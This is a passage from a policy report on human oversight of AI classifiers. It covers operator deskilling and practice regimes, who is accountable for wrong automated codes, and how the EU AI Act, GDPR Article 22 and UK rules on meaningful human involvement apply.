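Regulators differ on whether to set a quota. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends manual flying in both training and normal service, but advises airlines against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It recommends that captains choose suitable moments based on weather, traffic and workload. However, the 2016 audit shows what can happen when a regulator recommends practice without measuring it. A provisional minimum seems safer for coding or moderation, where a busy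 manager can easily postpone practice, provided the organisation adjusts the minimum when test results come in.

### Practice for people who work with a classifier

Gan and Gan suggest adopting the main parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervision for people who return after falling below the minimum. For an injury coder, this could mean working one shift a month from the original reports, with the classifier's codes hidden. The shift would also produce blind labels for retraining the classifier and measuring its accuracy.

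People should also get a share of the easy cases, because otherwise they practise only on residual cases. Tomašev and colleagues propose that systems occasionally give people tasks that would normally go to a machine, purely to maintain human skill. In the earlier handover example, the classifier took 7,000 easy cases a month and got 97 percent right, while operators had got 91.4 percent of them right. Returning 5 percent of these cases would give operators 350 a month, about 12 hours of work at two minutes each. If the operators' answers were final, the records would contain about 20 more errors a month.

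However, the operator can code these cases without seeing the classifier's code, and a specialist can then choose the code to record when the two disagree. They would disagree on at most about 40 cases a month in this example. This avoids most of the extra errors and gives operators feedback on their own judgement. The 350 cases should cover a range of codes, including rare ones.

Systems that assign cases according to operators' current accuracy can erode their skill. The method that Mou and colleagues tested gives fewer cases to an operator whose accuracy is falling. This suits an operator who is tired and will recover with rest, but one who is out of practice gets even less practice and becomes less accurate still. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) identifies this feedback between reliance and skill, rather than AI assistance itself, as the source of long-run risk.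 Organisations that use such systems should therefore set aside practice cases that the system can't reassign.

Tests without AI suggestions show whether the practice is enough. They need new cases with settled answers, and they need both right and wrong codes, since someone who rejected every code would catch every error. Small tests are imprecise. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 wrong and 100 right codes estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, someone with a measured detection rate of 50 percent could have a true rate anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent. Such a test can reveal a serious gap in a team's ability, but it is not precise enough to rank individuals or detect a small month-to-month decline.

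Testing people with the checker, people without it, and the checker alone can also reveal automation bias. In the illustration, people with the intermediate checker should catch 91 percent of errors, while the checker alone would catch about 80 percent. If people using it catch only 80 percent, they add nothing, either because they defer to it or because they recognise only the errors it also flags.

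Beginners need training sets of past cases with settled answers, starting with clear examples and moving on to exceptions and borderline cases. They should answer before they see the correct code and the reason for it. For live work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking each junior's progress, assigning tasks at the edge of their ability and gradually withdrawing the machine's help. This is still a proposal. Tracking progress also requires correct answers, which routine records don't always provide.

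### Evidence that practice works

The best evidence comes from other kinds of work. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that airport screeners need initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection rates. Their work is fairly close to checking a classifier, because they also look for rare problems among many harmless cases. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners must attend remedial training if their monthly results on projected threat images fall below a set standard.

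Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. The study was observational, so pilots who liked flying by hand may have been better at it and more likely to practise. Gan and Gan also cite a review that found simulation with deliberate practice more effective than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills.

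There is less evidence on how to preserve people's skill while they use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people's later skill was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning independently than to how often they had asked for help. It recommends interfaces that encourage a first attempt, delay help or give partial hints, but the experiment did not establish that these work. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested interface changes and found that metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to reflect on their thinking, reduced how much they left to an AI assistant. That is encouraging, but people who rely less on an AI assistant won't necessarily work better without it.

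None of these studies shows how many unaided shifts an injury coder or moderator needs, so the figures of one shift a month and 5 percent of easy cases are only starting points to test.

### When skill costs more than it is worth

The case against keeping people in practice is strongest where the classifier is clearly better than they are. The 20 extra errors a month from practice on live cases add up to about 2,400 over ten years. Suppose the main benefit comes once a decade, when the codebook changes and people have to take back 3,000 cases a month for a year. To make up for the earlier errors, practised operators would have to be almost 7 percentage points more accurate than unpractised ones on those 36,000 cases. They may well be, but it isn't safe to assume so. If a specialist settles the disagreements, practice mainly takes up staff time, and the case for it is much stronger.

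*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) analyses this trade-off with an economic model of a firm whose AI outperforms its workers when it functions. Keeping workers involved lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs that skill less often. If workers cannot change employers, the firm should involve the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. If workers can leave, the firm may do better to invest in the more skilled, who are attracted to jobs that improve their abilities. A coding office might favour its more skilled workers for this commercial reason, but doing so won't necessarily produce the reserve it needs in an emergency.

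The evidence that AI causes a loss of skill in real work is also thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence as one contested study of colonoscopy in Poland, experience from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. This is a good reason to measure skill before paying for an expensive programme, but a weaker reason to do nothing, since few studies have followed people who stopped doing the work almost entirely.

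Some skills can be allowed to fade. Coders need to be able to apply a definition to an unfamiliar report and notice when a plausible code breaks a rule, but they don't need to remember thousands of code numbers they can look up or work as fast as they did before the handover. Regulators also adjust requirements to the need for human intervention. For example, a newer US rule, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, lets each "self-reliant-mitigation" reactor facility design its own programme for maintaining proficiency and sets no minimum number of shifts.

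### Simulation, a second system or stopping work

Simulation is better than live practice when the relevant cases are rare, when mistakes would harm someone, or when the classifier is so accurate that people would mostly confirm correct answers. It is easy to set up for classification because an old report on a screen looks much like a new one. However, exercises become predictable. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites a NASA study in which pilots' trained responses to abnormal events did not necessarily carry over to less predictable situations. A useful exercise for coders would therefore include new types of accident and draft definitions from the next codebook, without telling coders which reports are difficult.

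A second automated system is a better fallback when the likely problem is an outage or a fault in one supplier's software, and tests show that the second system catches enough errors on its own. The organisation may then need little or no human reserve. A second system is a poor fallback when the codebook changes if both systems learned from labels made under the old one. Gan and Gan warn of a similar problem when a human reviewer and a second model rely on the same incorrect reference material.

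Stopping work is the safest choice when a wrong decision would do more harm than a late one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could delay some injury codes for weeks without hurting anyone, but a moderation team can't leave threats of violence unreviewed for that long. A pause also has to last until something has improved, for example until the classifier has been repaired or staff have been trained.

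The timing of the pause affects how much skill staff need at the start. In the example with a four-period training delay, suppose the organisation can postpone two periods' work. If it postpones the first two periods' work, staff lose skill while they wait and still need a starting stock of 1.372. If it postpones the last two periods' work until the new training takes effect, they need only 1/0.9, or 1.11.

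## Who answers for a classification

An operator's name often stays on a record after a classifier has taken over most of the judgement behind it. Suppose a European insurer uses a classifier to code a gym accident, and the code helps decide whether the insurer replaces the injured worker's lost wages. The classifier records a fall from a height, but the employer reported a wet floor, so the insurer stops the payment. The worker needs someone to correct the code and may also want to know who is to blame for it.

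### When an operator can fairly take the blame

Blaming an operator for a wrong code is fair only if the operator had the authority to change it and the information, time and skill to judge it. If the software locks every code with a probability above 0.95, an operator who notices a mistake in a locked code has no authority to fix it. An operator who sees the code but not the worker's own description lacks the information to judge it.

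Time is the easiest condition to test. If checking a code against the report takes two minutes, an operator can check 30 an hour. An employer who sets a target of 100 an hour has in effect decided that 70 codes won't be properly checked, even if operators are told to be careful.

An operator can be partly at fault for lacking skill, for example if they skipped practice that the employer offered. But if the classifier has classified nearly all the falls and the employer provided no other practice, the employer caused the lack of skill. The operator should still tell the employer if they can no longer judge such cases.

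One person's blame for a wrong classification does not reduce another's. If the operator read "slipped on wet floor" and clicked "accept" anyway, and the manager had set an impossible target, both did something wrong.

### One wrong code at each stage of a handover

| Stage | How the claim gets the wrong code | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The operator chooses it without seeing the classifier's answer | The operator, if they had the time, information and skill to choose correctly |
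| Suggestions | The operator accepts the classifier's code | The operator, or the employer if it made proper checking impossible |
| Confident cases alone | The classifier assigns it and no operator sees it | Whoever set the threshold, and the employer |
| Audit only | The classifier assigns it and the audit sample misses it | The employer, including the managers who designed the audit |

Responsibility shifts most when the classifier starts to settle the cases it is confident about alone. In the earlier handover example, it settled 7,000 cases a month and got 210 wrong. The person who set the threshold could not have known which cases would be wrong, but could have estimated how many. That person answers for accepting that number of errors and for checking whether they fall mainly on one group of people. The employer has to make sure that someone can correct the errors. The operators who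 handle the other 3,000 cases have no part in them.

An auditor who checks 300 of 100,000 cases has a 0.3 percent chance of seeing this claim. The auditor answers for the cases in the sample, and the managers answer for the sample's size and for what they do with the results.

A supplier shares the responsibility if it misled the insurer. It might have advertised 97 percent accuracy when that figure measured agreement with its own operator labels, or known that the classifier confuses slips with falls from a height and not said so. The insurer would have chosen its threshold based on false information.

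The operators from whose old labels the classifier learned this mistake are less directly responsible for it. Each answers for the original wrong code but had no control over how often a machine would repeat it. Whoever chose those labels as training data without checking them against a gold standard was in a much better position to prevent the error.

### Blame on the nearest person

In practice, blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight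 447. Public accounts of both stressed human error, although automated systems had given the operators confusing information.

The insurer could do the same by telling the worker that a trained member of staff had reviewed the claim, which might be true even if the review took three seconds. Operators can still be at fault, but Elish's idea is a good reason to ask how much control they had before blaming them.

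In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), as quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Ben Green argues that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that they "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". An oversight rule could therefore do harm by making a bad system look acceptable.

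In the earlier model of the training loop, reviewers who accept 90 percent of a classifier's answers unchecked cut the error rate only from 20 to 18.5 percent. Yet an agency that would never let that classifier decide cases alone might adopt it with these reviewers.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This supports Green's doubts about oversight, though people and AI together could do worse than the AI alone and still do better than people alone. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm.

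### The case for a named person

The strongest reason to keep a named human decision-maker, even one who catches few errors, is that the injured worker needs someone who will listen to facts the classifier never had, give reasons and restart the payment. Without a named person, the operator can blame the threshold, the manager can blame the supplier and the supplier can blame the training data. A person who expects to defend a decision also has a reason to refuse impossible working conditions, such as a target of 100 checks an hour, provided they can refuse without losing their job.

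This argument still holds, though Elish and Green give good reasons to be careful about whom to name. The insurer could name one manager who answers for the threshold, another for staffing and training, and a case handler who can reverse the decision. The case handler would owe the worker an explanation but wouldn't take the blame for a threshold that someone else chose. Under British banking regulation, senior managers similarly hold named responsibilities, and regulators can act against those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area.

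A named manager can answer for every decision the classifier makes automatically, as long as people can easily reach someone who will reconsider one. Where the classifier is clearly more accurate than its operators, giving them the final say on each case could add errors.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but the main ones don't yet apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, their start date was moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the fields, and medical devices among the products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, attributes the delay partly to late technical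 standards.

Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the article lists five things overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

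The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together, the two articles cover authority, information and skill. Neither mentions time, although one could argue that an operator with 36 seconds per case lacks the necessary support.

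According to Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before the deployer acts on it. Because they are all checking the system's answer, the same wrong suggestion could anchor all their judgments.

An organisation that trains a classifier on its own operators' labels and uses it under its own name is normally both provider and deployer, so it can't pass responsibility to a supplier. An organisation that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it, perhaps by retraining it, can also become the provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then tell the organisation about "known limitations and failure modes", unless that provider had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk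 one.

The Act doesn't settle who pays compensation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Wilson and colleagues point out that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that a human was involved. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They could help a patient injured because faulty software missed a cancer, but probably not a worker who lost only money.

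### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as the health data in an injury report. The insurer could therefore let the classifier stop payments by itself only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, it would also need suitable safeguards.

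An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by saying that someone else makes the final decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this defence. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind this information, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

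The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it generally didn't have the information.

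The same reasoning could apply to a classifier. If an outside supplier codes the worker's claim and the insurer nearly always acts on the code, the supplier may count legally as the decision-maker. The case concerned two separate companies, so it is less clear what follows when an organisation's own operators nearly always accept its classifier's suggestions. The court also set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

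### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Many significant decisions such as these are now lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use health data remain restricted, so the insurer would need explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal basis for the decision.

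Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). The person involved should:

- review the decision before it takes effect
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- take account of the relevant data
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks

This applies to every decision, so under this guidance any case that the classifier settles alone is solely automated. That remains true even if people designed the system, a manager chose the threshold carefully, and spot checks or later audits are thorough.

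At the suggestion stage, who answers for a classification depends on what the operator actually does. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes a tool that rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but only glances at the red applicants before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as rubber stamps, and therefore as solely automated. For the same job, a person may therefore weigh up the successful applicants while the rest are rejected on their score alone. Most of the employers the regulator examined thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that in practice the tools were making them.

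A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that operators are approving suggestions without checking them. Suppose two operators each accept 98 percent of suggestions. One reads every report and finds that the classifier is nearly always right, while the other reads nothing. Planting errors among the suggestions would distinguish the two operators better than the acceptance rate does. For example, the first might catch 60 out of 100 planted errors and the second only two.

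The guidance may change. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 29 May, that the ICO expected to publish a final version in the summer, and that the statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

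The test for Britain's intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have changed the result but never looked at it.

### Which work the rules cover

| Classification work | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 and the UK rules |
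|---|---|---|
| Injury coding for national statistics | Not on the high-risk list | Normally not covered, because the code decides nothing about the worker |
| Coding claims for lost wages | High-risk if a public authority uses it to decide eligibility for essential benefits; a private insurer's claims handling is not listed | Covered if the code alone stops a payment |
| Sorting job applicants | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Covered if no one properly reviews a rejection |
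| Breast screening software | Normally high-risk as a medical device, with duties from August 2028 | Probably not covered while a radiologist really decides |
| Content moderation | Not on the high-risk list | Unlikely for one deleted post, more likely if someone loses an account they live on |

The AI Act exempts some systems in the listed fields that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, is more relevant to content moderation. It requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, so platforms can't fully automate those decisions.

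The Act can also protect the operators. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or monitor and evaluate their performance. A program that sends each case to the operator most likely to classify it correctly could therefore be high-risk, even if the classifier is not.

### What the rules leave out about competence

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how they stay competent once AI does the routine work. Nor does it specify how to check that they can work when the AI is unavailable. A separate duty on training has become weaker. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026 they have only had to support its development, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.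 The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies.

The British draft calls for people who are trained and qualified to understand the system, but such people may not be able to do the work without it. An operator could know all the classifier's weaknesses and still have forgotten the codebook's definition of a fall from a height. Nuclear regulators address this problem by requiring a minimum number of shifts. There is so little evidence that a single minimum for all classification work would be arbitrary, but a law could reasonably require organisations to test their operators without the classifier and keep the results.

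### Operators as the source of the training data

Operators also influence decisions they never see, because their past labels trained the classifier. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, 36 percent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52 percent believed they were training it to replace other people's. The survey recorded workers' beliefs rather than what employers had told them, its sample is small, and the union that helped run it campaigns for better conditions.

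The survey also suggests that many data workers don't meet the conditions for being blamed. Of those surveyed, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short for accurate work.

In Europe, a label stored with an operator's name is that person's personal data, so the employer has to tell the operator what it will use the label for. Estimating each operator's error rate is probably profiling, which the GDPR defines to include the analysis of performance at work. But data protection rights don't give operators a share of the savings, and they end if the employer makes the labels truly anonymous.

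Some companies pay people to produce training data. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. These contractors at least know they are selling training data. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who had worked for Meta compared AI to a car, with humans as the fuel. An injury coder, by contrast, is paid to code reports, and the employer gets the training data at no extra cost.

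Employers can reasonably argue against individual ownership of labels because they have already paid for the labels, the codebook and the engineers, and one person's codes are a tiny part of an archive of 1.3 million cases. But this is a poor argument for secrecy, since telling operators how the organisation uses their work takes few resources.

A share of the savings might also be worth less than operators expect. The handover in the earlier example saves 14,000 minutes of work a month, or about 233 hours, which comes to €70,000 a year at €25 an hour. If ten operators shared a tenth of that, each would get €700 a year. The hours saved equal about one and a half full-time jobs, and someone who lost a full-time job at that rate would lose about €48,000 a year. Severance pay, retraining or a guaranteed transfer to other work would therefore matter much more to that person than a bonus.

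TikTok moderators in Berlin who faced the closure of their team went on strike in July 2025 with the slogan "We trained your machines". Their union, ver.di, demanded severance pay of three years' salary and notice periods 12 months longer, rather than a continuing share of what the AI saved. TikTok said the reorganisation would streamline its work and improve efficiency, and refused to negotiate with the union. The company was moving work to other people as well as to AI.

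Outsourcing makes it harder to find an employer who will take responsibility. In 2025 GlobalLogic, a contractor, dismissed more than 200 people who had been evaluating Google's AI products. Wired reported that GlobalLogic appeared to be using raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically. Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions.

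German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have limited powers in such disputes. An employer planning a major change has to negotiate with the council, which can usually force a settlement on compensation for job losses but can't veto the change. The council also has a say over technology that can monitor employees' performance. None of these powers gives operators a right to payment when their labels train a model.

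The contract that ended a strike by US video game actors in 2025 requires companies to get actors' consent before making digital replicas of them, and lets actors suspend that consent during a strike. A collective agreement would suit operators better than individual consent, because a classifier blends many people's decisions, whereas a replica imitates one recognisable person. The agreement could require the employer to announce any use of operators' decisions for training, protect jobs for a set period and pay for operators' retraining.

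### Records of who decided what

Anyone who later asks who decided the worker's claim will need records made at the time.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The report and other information on the operator's screen | Whether the operator could have recognised the error |
| The classifier's version, code and probability | What the machine contributed |
| The threshold, who approved it and on what evidence | Who accepted the expected number of errors |
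| The operator's first and final answers, and whether the first was blind | Whether the operator made an independent judgement |
| Time spent, the target and the backlog that day | Whether there was time to check |
| The operator's permissions, training and latest unaided test | Whether the operator had the authority and skill |
| Any appeal or reversal, with the name of the person who decided it | Who reconsidered the case |
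| Whether the label went into training data | Which later models may have learned the error |

The records might show that the classifier gave "fall from a height" a probability of 0.96 and that no operator opened the claim. They might also show that a manager had lowered the threshold from 0.97 to 0.95 two weeks earlier to clear a backlog, without testing the new value. In that case, the manager bears far more responsibility than anyone in the coding team.

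The legal minimum is lower. Under the ICO draft, organisations should record how a person was involved in a decision. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months. The logs have to identify the people who checked a result only if the system is used for remote biometric identification. Six months is too short if the worker can appeal after a year. The insurer should keep the records until the time for appeals has passed. It should also keep a working copy of each model version until then, so that it can reproduce the original result.

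Such detailed records also let an employer monitor every operator's speed and mistakes. One safeguard is to store names separately from the decisions and link them only for a complaint, an audit or an agreed skills test. Operators should be able to see their own records, since they may need them to show that they had only 36 seconds to check a claim.
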